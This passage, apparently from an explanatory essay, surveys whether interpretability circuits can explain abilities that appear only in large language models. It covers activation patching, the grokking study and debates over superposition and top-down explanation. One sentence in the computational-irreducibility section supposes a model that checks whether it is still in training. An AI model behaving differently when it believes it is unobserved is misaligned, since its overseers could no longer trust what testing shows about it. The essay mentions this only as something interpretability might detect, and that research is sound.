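# Can Local Circuits Explain Capabilities That Appear Only at Scale?

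## What circuits and emergent capabilities are

In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, people explain a neural network's behaviour by examining the computation inside it. They usually explain it in terms of circuits. A circuit is a small set of the network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. Researchers have described circuits for comparing numbers, continuing a repeated phrase and working out who receives a drink in a sentence. However, much of the interest in large language models is in abilities that smaller models lack, called emergent capabilities. Researchers have not settled whether circuits can explain these capabilities, partly for technical reasons and partly because people use "local" and "emergent" to mean different things.

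### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. At each token's position, the network holds a vector, a long list of numbers that initially represents the token itself. A stack of layers then modifies these vectors. Each layer has two parts: attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. For example, at the end of a sentence, a head may put most of its weight on a name near the beginning and copy information about that name forward. The MLP transforms the information at each position separately. MLPs often retrieve stored facts as well, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

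Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output, so that the vector at any depth is a running total:

vector after layer n = starting vector + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. Every component reads from it and writes to it, but the stream itself does no processing. Because the outputs are added together, a researcher can remove one head's contribution from the sum and see what changes. A contribution stays in the stream until a later component deletes it, so a head in layer 2 can directly affect a head in layer 10. This makes the number of possible connections very large. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and *Query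 Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) counts 32,491 connections among its components.

If a model is represented as a graph, with its components as nodes and the connections between them as edges, a circuit is a subgraph that produces a particular behaviour. In practice the definition is looser. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses "circuit" for any sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. The paper points out that what counts as a circuit depends on how the researcher draws the graph, selects the edges and measures the recovery.

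### How researchers find a circuit

The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small does this. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small's average difference was 3.56, and it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

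To find a circuit, a researcher starts with a clean run, recording the activity of every component while the model processes an ordinary prompt. The researcher then does a corrupted run, using a prompt that lacks the cue the task depends on. Wang and colleagues used the same templates with three unrelated names, something like "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". The sentence is still grammatical, but no name repeats, so there is no right answer. In the third step, activation patching, the researcher runs the clean prompt again but replaces one component's activity with its activity from the corrupted run. If the logit difference falls sharply, the answer depended on something that component was carrying. The researcher can also patch in the other direction, restoring one component's clean activity in a corrupted run to test whether it is enough to bring the answer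 back.

Ablation means removing a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, its average or its value on another input. Using zero can disrupt later components, which may rely on the earlier component's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they replaced each head's output with its average over three-name sentences of the same template. This removes information about which name repeats but preserves the information that a name belongs in that position. Different forms of ablation can yield different circuits for the same model and task.

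The researchers worked backwards from the output, using a finer version of patching that alters a head's signal along only one route. A few heads in the late layers, called name movers, put most of their attention on "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Another set of heads steers the name movers towards "Mary" by suppressing their attention to "John". This second set depends on earlier heads that are active at the second "John" and signal that the name has already occurred. Together, the heads carry out an algorithm that finds the names, discards the one that repeats and outputs the one that remains. The complete circuit has 26 heads and uses 1.1% of the possible pairs of head and token position.

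Tracing all that by hand is slow, and later methods automate it by giving every edge a score:

edge score = average over prompts of (full model's performance − performance with that edge patched)

If patching an edge lowers the average logit difference from 4.0 to 3.1, the edge scores 0.9. An algorithm called ACDC works backwards from the output and prunes every edge whose score falls below a threshold, but it needs a new run of the model for each edge it tests. Edge attribution patching needs much less computation. It estimates each score by multiplying the difference between the clean and corrupted signals on an edge by the sensitivity of the output to that signal. Barez and colleagues explain that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all the edges. The researcher can then keep only the highest-scoring edges, say the top thousand.

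However, patching two edges together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate scores. For example, when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers in the IOI circuit at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, compensated. A method that tests one edge at a time can easily miss such components.

What remains after pruning is a candidate, and the usual test of it is faithfulness, which measures how closely the circuit running alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and computes

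faithfulness = (circuit on clean prompts − full model on corrupted prompts) ÷ (full model on clean prompts − full model on corrupted prompts)

In a hypothetical example, the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 on clean prompts and 0.5 on corrupted ones, and the circuit alone reaches 3.3. The circuit's faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) ÷ (4.0 − 0.5), or 0.8. A circuit that matched the model would score 1, and one that did no better than the model does on corrupted prompts would score 0. Scores can also fall outside this range. In IOI, some of GPT-2 small's heads make the correct name less likely, so a circuit that left them out might reach 4.7 and score 1.2. Omitting those heads would make the circuit better at the task but a less accurate representation of the model.

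Wang and colleagues reported a simpler ratio that omits the corrupted baseline. By that measure, their circuit came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, or 87% of its performance. They cautioned that if a model has two redundant pathways, either one alone may look faithful while half the mechanism is missing. So they also tested completeness, meaning whether the circuit and model still behave alike when both lose the same heads. The two stayed alike for most choices of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left them as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the whole effect.

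### From neurons to attribution graphs

Heads and whole MLPs are coarse units, and each does many unrelated jobs. Single neurons inside an MLP are finer units, but they are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis for large language models, because polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways.

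Sparse features are meant to address that problem. A researcher trains an auxiliary network to re-express the model's activity as a combination of many directions, with a penalty that keeps all but a few of them at zero on any given input. Each direction is a feature, and ideally it stands for one concept, such as a city or a tone of voice. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained auxiliary networks for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, with up to 30 million features, of which roughly a hundred are active at any one token. Features are often narrower than researchers would like. When the same researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", they found no feature that was active on all twelve.

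A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input using sparse features. Researchers can then substitute it for the MLP and examine the features to see what the layer computed. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs, so researchers have shorter chains of features to trace. The imitation is imperfect. When transcoder features replaced every MLP in an 18-layer research model, the modified model had the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts.

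An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, which features influenced which others and the output. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has a path from each of "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote the word's first letter, to features that promote "DAG". The weight of an edge is the activity of the source feature times the strength of its connection to the target. To make these weights sum correctly, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and hold fixed the positions that each attention head draws on. As a result, the graph doesn't show why a head draws on a particular position. On "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it links the earlier "Sally" to the predicted "Sally" but omits that a head attended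 to that word because "Aunt" came before it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to cover attention. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have re-implemented the basic method, with support for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

### Two meanings of "local"

A circuit can be local in extent, meaning that it covers a small part of the network, as the 26 IOI heads do. It can also be local in origin, meaning that someone derived it from one prompt or a narrow set of prompts and it may not hold elsewhere. A circuit can easily be local in one sense but not the other. An attribution graph, for example, comes from a single prompt but can run through every layer and contain hundreds of nodes even after pruning. Wu and Barez use "local" only for origin. They contrast local "query circuits", which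 explain the answer to one prompt, with global "capability circuits", which explain a skill across a dataset. By that usage, the small IOI circuit is global.

It is not very global, though. Fifteen templates are a narrow sample of English, and the model can behave differently on sentences that depart from them slightly. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from under 1%, and the suppressing heads attended to a word that the original analysis had not needed to consider. Ameisen and colleagues likewise describe their own graphs as only locally valid, and they set the field the goal of finding a circuit whose units and connections hold for all inputs.

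Someone who thinks that advanced abilities draw on the whole network objects to explanations that are local in extent, meaning that they cover only a small part of it. A separate concern is about origin, because a graph made from one prompt may be useless for the next. Testing more prompts could address this second concern without making the circuit any bigger.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the usual definition of emergence for language models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and add that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training),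 while Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. This gap suggests that the threshold depends on more than the ability itself, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it. Researchers still dispute whether these jumps are real or result from how tests are scored.

The other meaning is older and comes from the study of complex systems. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, trace it through the physicist Philip Anderson, whose 1972 essay "More Is Different" argued that large aggregates have properties that cannot be deduced from those of a few particles. In the recent version by David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, emergence requires a higher-level description, in which a few variables summarise the activity of many components and predict the system's behaviour so well that knowing the underlying details would not improve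 the prediction. Temperature and pressure do this for a gas, so one can predict that a sealed can will burst in a fire without knowing the positions of the molecules inside.

This definition does not directly depend on size or surprise. A test score can jump when no simpler description of the network is available, and a simpler description can become available while scores rise gradually, so Berti and colleagues hold that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the complex-systems sense. They prefer to ask whether a compact circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on that circuit changes the behaviour, and whether knowing the circuit is enough to predict the behaviour without the individual weights. Such evidence has begun to appear for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues catalogued have never been tested this way.

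### The questions in dispute

IOI is an awkward model case for explaining emergent capabilities, because GPT-2 small already does it almost perfectly. The circuit shows that people can break down a behaviour that a small model already has, but it leaves open whether an account of parts can explain an ability that only large models have. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that rival circuits can fit a simple copying task equally well, which makes it unclear whether any one of them explains the behaviour.

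Researchers give roughly three answers. Some hold that large models are built from parts like those in small ones, so finding and connecting enough circuits will eventually explain what the whole model can do. Others think a higher-level description explains a large model's abilities, and that researchers should look for it from the top down and treat circuits as details of how the network happens to implement it. A third, more practical group, whose approach Barez and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability, would judge any explanation by its usefulness, such as whether it helps someone predict, repair or monitor a model.

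## The case for explaining large models through their circuits

Researchers who expect circuits to explain large models usually start from three claims that Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues made about image-recognition networks in their 2020 essay *Zoom In*. They proposed that features are the basic units of a network, that weighted connections join features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits turn up in different networks (the universality hypothesis). In the usual example of a circuit, a neuron that responds to cars receives signals from neurons that respond to wheels. Wheels in the lower part of an object are good evidence that it is a car.

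Universality matters most for large models. If it is true, what researchers learn from a small network carries over to a big one, so they don't have to start again with each new model. An emergent capability would then be a new arrangement of familiar parts, or a part that had grown strong enough to affect the output. The list of parts could still be very long. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects a model to contain millions of interacting circuits, of which researchers have traced only a few. In one that finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". Amodei bet that within five to ten years this kind of work would lead to an "MRI for AI" that could reliably diagnose problems in very advanced models.

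All this assumes that people can understand what a network has learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important to an intelligent system's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and the right tools. In its weak form, it is that they can understand most of it. But a model might rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which nobody can translate into human terms. If a large model relied heavily on such concepts, a complete set of circuits would show how its parts connect, but people could not understand what many of those parts represent.

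Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture. They don't argue that it is true, only that the field cannot succeed without at least the weak form. Their reason for looking inside a network is that if it handles new cases correctly, it must have picked up some regularity in its training data, so its steps amount to an implicit explanation that researchers can try to extract. A network that has only memorised its examples contains much less to extract. In the clearest success of the circuits approach, a small transformer both memorised its examples and learned to handle new cases in a single training run.

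### How a small transformer adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but still failed on the others. After around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

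By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network turns addition into rotation. It first places each number on a circle. For a given frequency k, the number a sits at the angle w × a, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. With k = 14, the number 100 lands 44/113 of a turn around the circle and 50 lands 22/113 of a turn around. (Whole turns make no difference.)

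The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two positions, in line with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The result is the position of the sum, 66/113 of the way around the circle. The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn leads back to the start.

It remains to find which number belongs at that position. For every candidate answer c, the network computes a score:

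cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the question, so the output weights can store them, and this step needs only multiplication by constants and addition. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is at the same position on the circle as the sum. On the k = 14 circle, 37 is 66/113 of a turn around, as is the sum, so 37 scores 1.

One circle isn't enough, because a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one. The number 45 is next to 37 on the k = 14 circle and scores 0.998. The network therefore does the same computation on five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. On the k = 35 circle, 45 is almost directly opposite 37 and scores −0.99. If all five circles had equal weight, 37 would total 5 and 45 only about 1.4.

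Nanda and colleagues intervened on the network to test whether it used the algorithm they had proposed, since a different algorithm could give the same answers. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 each closely followed a simple formula in sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing those neurons' activity with the formula's values raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70%, so what their explanation left out was mostly noise.

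This is much stronger evidence than researchers have for the IOI circuit. The algorithm accounts for nearly everything the network does, and the researchers could check it on every possible input, so the explanation is not local in either sense. Working with a tiny network that does one thing made this easier. The algorithm also uses mathematics that people already knew, so we can learn little from it about whether larger models have alien concepts.

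### Gradual parts and a sudden ability

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was present in earlier versions of the network. They used two main progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when the researchers keep only the five key frequencies in its output, so it falls as the trigonometric circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when they remove only those frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to depend more on the circuit and less on memorised answers.

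| Epochs | Phase | Ordinary test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | Suddenly drops | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For about 8,000 epochs, then, the test score showed no progress while the network built the circuit that would later solve the task. The score stayed low because the memorised answers interfered. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), describe them as noise that drowned out the general algorithm on unseen pairs. Training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights, and the trigonometric circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs. During cleanup, weight decay removed the memorised answers and the test score jumped. Without weight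 decay or some similar pressure, the networks did not grok.

People who favour circuits think emergent capabilities should be explained this way. The ability appeared suddenly, but the parts behind it grew gradually, and a measure based on those parts changed long before the test score did. If researchers could build such measures for large language models, they might be able to predict a capability before it appears.

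The network's jump came from more training while its size stayed the same, so the study is at best an analogy for abilities that appear in larger models. Nanda and colleagues also needed the finished network to identify which five frequencies to track, so nobody could have used these measures to anticipate the jump the first time. They acknowledge that they cannot predict when a jump will happen, that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that the measures apply only to this task.

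The algorithm recurs elsewhere, as the universality hypothesis would suggest. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes image generators that do modular addition on pictures and combine periodic features through the same trigonometric identities. However, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that models without attention can use algorithms that don't depend on those identities. The mechanism a network learns therefore seems to depend on its architecture as well as its task. Induction heads, which continue repeated phrases, are the best-known candidates for universal parts in language models.

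### Superposition and the challenge to it

When researchers tried to do the same in larger networks, they found neurons that responded to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network spreads each concept over many neurons. The resulting patterns can overlap and seldom interfere with each other, because only a few concepts are likely to be active at once. Which concepts share a neuron is then close to arbitrary, so reading neurons one at a time would be hopeless, and researchers would first have to untangle the concepts.

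Sparse features were the field's attempt to do that. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million of them in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers who use sparse features are also studying an approximation of the model.

Nick Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, had helped make the case for superposition, but he publicly changed his mind in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the early evidence was misleading and that researchers can read most neurons directly. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. *Zoom In* had also shown a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons.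 Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that he knows of no other published example.

The experiment most relevant to scale is Cammarata's retraining of InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. After retraining, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts, rather than packing unrelated concepts together as one would expect if superposition were the right explanation. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one might have separate neurons for specific cars.

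If language models work the same way, a large model's parts would be finer versions of a small model's parts, which would support the circuits view. But telling more kinds of car apart is a gradual improvement, and it's unclear whether the same account would cover an ability that a small model lacks entirely.

Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, though both the models and the tools have changed since then.

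Cammarata accepts that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activity and on how broadly one defines a job. He explains most of the apparently unrelated triggers by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's job branches out during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs. But almost any two triggers can be linked through enough intermediate steps, so the explanation is convincing mainly where researchers have watched the neuron develop. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who led the modular-addition study and is now at Google DeepMind, thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

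### Testing whether neurons are readable

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), relies less on such judgements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, then checked what one could do with the descriptions alone. They used a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts that sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks.

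In the first test, a second model read a neuron's description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison because even a vague description such as "Colorado" would rule out most random passages. In a harder second test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its activity with what a model had predicted, token by token, from the description. For strong activity, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. They also used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if the descriptions had failed to capture what the neurons respond to.

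Researchers outside Goodfire have found similar results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, show that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as features from sparse autoencoders, a common kind of auxiliary network, and they use neurons to trace circuits. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's running total. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and adds "John" in both cases. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

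It is less clear that circuits stay simple as models grow. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the activity in their model's expert neurons at each step, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and counted the neurons each one needed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of non-expert models, though in one of them only by a factor of 1.4. Larger models may use a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but an explanation would still have to cover more neurons.

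### From readable neurons to behaviour

Someone could understand each of those 286,000 neurons and still not know why the model wrote what it did. Arora and colleagues begin their paper by granting that the high-level concepts a network computes with need not correspond to single neurons. Several critics of Goodfire make a similar point about the whole field. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks that Cammarata's essay doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, *Media Monitor* reports. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

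Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), suggests in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* testing whether the explanations help in unfamiliar situations, such as nonsense text, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. An explanation would have to tell researchers more about what the model will do than they could guess from reading the prompt. This is a sensible test for emergent capabilities too, because people failed to predict them from smaller models.

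Cammarata concedes much of this. According to *Media Monitor*, he says that readable neurons are not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. But he sees a benefit in being able to study the network itself. Researchers can now follow data through its neurons and circuits, and have AI agents run large-scale experiments to test their explanations. Tigges and colleagues made a start by sorting each neuron's activity according to which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used the result. Sorted this way, most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

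Some evidence also suggests that a behaviour can be spread over many neurons and still be readable. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally stood for related concepts. But small models can also recall facts. To explain an ability that only large models have, researchers would need to show how thousands of readable parts combine to produce it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that this step may be difficult or even impossible. They compare it to physics, where it is not generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particles.

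## The case for explaining large models from the top down

People who prefer to work from the top down also argue from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted reductionism, the view that everything in nature obeys the same few fundamental laws. But he objected to the further idea that someone who knows those laws can work out from them how large things behave.

One of Anderson's examples is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogens. It turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second, as the nitrogen slips through to the other side. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does the same at a tenth of that rate. Nobody had observed the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride doing it, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never does. The same laws apply to all these molecules, but a sugar molecule keeps a left- or right-handed shape,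 and chemists need the idea of handedness to describe it. Ideas like this can be very hard to derive from the laws alone. Physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity after they had every law they needed.

By the same reasoning, someone could know every weight in a language model and still be unable to work out what it can do. But Anderson was more hopeful about starting with a known behaviour and analysing it into parts, as biologists did when they reduced genetics to biochemistry. Interpretability researchers mostly work this way. Wang and colleagues knew that GPT-2 small could pick the right name before they began looking for the attention heads responsible. So Anderson's argument is a good reason to doubt that circuits can be used to predict new abilities, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they can explain existing ones.

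### Complexity, size and edge cases

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied similar reasoning to AI in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers. He thinks researchers should start from higher-level patterns, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracing every molecule.

The main reason to explain large models from the top down is that they are complex systems, with weak, nonlinear connections among huge numbers of components. In a nonlinear system, the effect of changing two parts together can differ from the sum of the effects of changing each alone. Hendrycks points out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, and infers that studying components in isolation reveals much less than studying how they are organised.

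There is good evidence for such interactions. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from the IOI circuit, for example, backup heads compensated. But heads were still a sensible thing to study, and the circuit just had to include the backups. The connections also needn't all matter at once, since Tigges and colleagues could discard most of the activity in a model's expert neurons with little loss.

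Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, makes the stronger claim that nobody can analytically derive a network's large-scale behaviour from the activity of its neurons. Part of the evidence is that networks are sensitive to their starting weights. In one experiment Havlík cites, changing a single starting weight by about one ten-billionth could have the same effect as starting again with new random weights. This makes it hard to foresee which network training will produce, but researchers can still study the finished network, whose weights no longer change. Nanda and colleagues derived the behaviour of a nonlinear network from its weights when they explained modular addition, so the claim can't be true of all networks, though it may be true in practice of very large ones.

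Hendrycks also argues from size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and it seems unlikely that anyone could condense its behaviour into a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If someone could, Hendrycks suggests, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that did the same job. This is surely right about the paragraph, but something that is hard to summarise can still be explained part by part. Nobody could condense an encyclopaedia into a paragraph, yet each entry makes sense by itself. Language models also store a lot of facts, and a paragraph is enough to describe roughly how GPT-2 small picks the right name. The argument from size is more convincing for an ability that draws on much of the model at once, since there may be no small part of the model that explains it.

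The essay's other objection is that a short explanation covers what usually happens, whereas safety problems often arise in unusual situations that no simple rule covers. Hendrycks gives the example of a neuron in BERT, an early language model. The sentences that activated it most in one dataset shared a clear pattern, but in another dataset it responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence. Circuits have similar problems: the parts that DeepMind researchers had identified in the Chinchilla model performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. This seems to be Hendrycks's best argument against circuits, but it applies at least as strongly to higher-level descriptions, which leave out detail on purpose. If a circuit of 26 heads misses some edge cases, a single direction that represents honesty will probably miss more.

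### What counts as a higher-level description

If large models are like the weather, we should be able to identify their equivalents of temperature and pressure. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) require a few such summary variables as a minimum for calling a property emergent in the complex-systems sense. They also list five other conditions, and think at least some of them should hold.

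| Condition | What researchers would need to find | Evidence that Krakauer and colleagues discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding components produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description | Persuasive work on an image-type network and one candidate study of how a model acquires syntax |
| Criticality | The system reorganises abruptly, as water does when it freezes | Test scores jump, but it is unclear whether the network reorganises |
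| Compression | The network makes use of a compact internal model | A transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello represents the board, but there is only weak evidence that it uses this to choose legal moves |
| Novel bases | The network has a small internal "alphabet" for describing many inputs | Researchers know relatively little about this in language models |
| Generalisation | What the system learns on one task helps it with different tasks | There is some evidence, but several claimed abilities turned out to be fragile |

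They also distinguish two sources of complex behaviour. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as gases and crystals, it comes from simple interactions among nearly identical parts. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, it comes largely from a complex environment that the system has learned from or adapted to. This distinction weakens the comparison with the weather. Temperature is a good summary of a gas because its molecules are much alike and their differences average out. Training adjusts each weight in a language model individually, so averaging out the differences between weights may lose important information.

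A knowledge-in system can still have a good higher-level description. Birds in a flock keep apart from their neighbours, match their direction and stay close to the group, and as a result the flock avoids obstacles together. But Krakauer and colleagues think that to establish emergence in such a system, researchers have to describe both the overall pattern and the local mechanism behind it. Neither high test scores nor sudden jumps in performance are enough. A program that works only when complete will show a jump when someone adds the last piece, and they wouldn't call that emergence.

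By this standard, the jump in the modular-addition network proves nothing. The rotation algorithm may qualify as a higher-level description, though, because it is compact and predicts the network's answers. Nanda and colleagues found it by working upwards from the weights, so such a description doesn't have to come from a top-down method.

Krakauer and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that the evidence for emergence in language models was provocative but incomplete. Supporters of the top-down approach therefore can't assume that a big, complicated model has a simple higher-level description. They have to find one and look inside the model to check it.

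### Predicting a model without running it

The online essay *The limited upside of interpretability* discusses computational irreducibility, which provides another argument against circuits. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can predict its future state, so the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run. The solar system is reducible, since astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without working through every moment in between. Ecosystems are often irreducible because their many species interact in complicated ways and can create new conditions for one another.

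The essay predicts that advanced AI systems will be irreducible too. If so, the most efficient way to predict what a model will do in some environment is to run it there, and studying its circuits offers no shortcut. The essay cites as a warning the Human Brain Project, which spent $1.6 billion trying to simulate a brain from its neurons up and made little progress towards a causally accurate model. Coarser models can still make reliable predictions, but usually narrow ones. For instance, biologists can predict that most sexually reproducing species will have about as many male offspring as female, but they can't predict most other things about those species.

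All this depends on an analogy with ecosystems, and the author says only that irreducibility is plausible for AI. Even if the analogy holds, it rules out less than it appears to. A reader called Erik replied that nobody can predict which moves the chess program AlphaZero will make without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might learn something important by discovering that a model checks whether it is still in training, even if they cannot predict its every word. Irreducibility also limits prediction rather than explanation. The ecologists quoted in the essay say that people can often readily explain an ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight.

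### Finding and using a direction

These general arguments don't settle whether useful higher-level descriptions exist, so it makes sense to look at what top-down researchers have found. Hendrycks favours representation engineering, in which researchers identify a pattern across many neurons that represents a trait such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken it. The pattern is usually a direction in the residual stream. Sparse features are directions too, but researchers find them first and then work out what they mean, whereas in representation engineering they start by choosing the trait.

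In a common version, contrastive activation addition, the researcher collects many prompts that each have two possible answers, one showing the trait and one not. The researcher runs the model on both, records the residual stream at the last token and computes

direction = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

To steer the model, the researcher adds some amount of this direction while the model is running:

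steered activity = original activity + strength × direction

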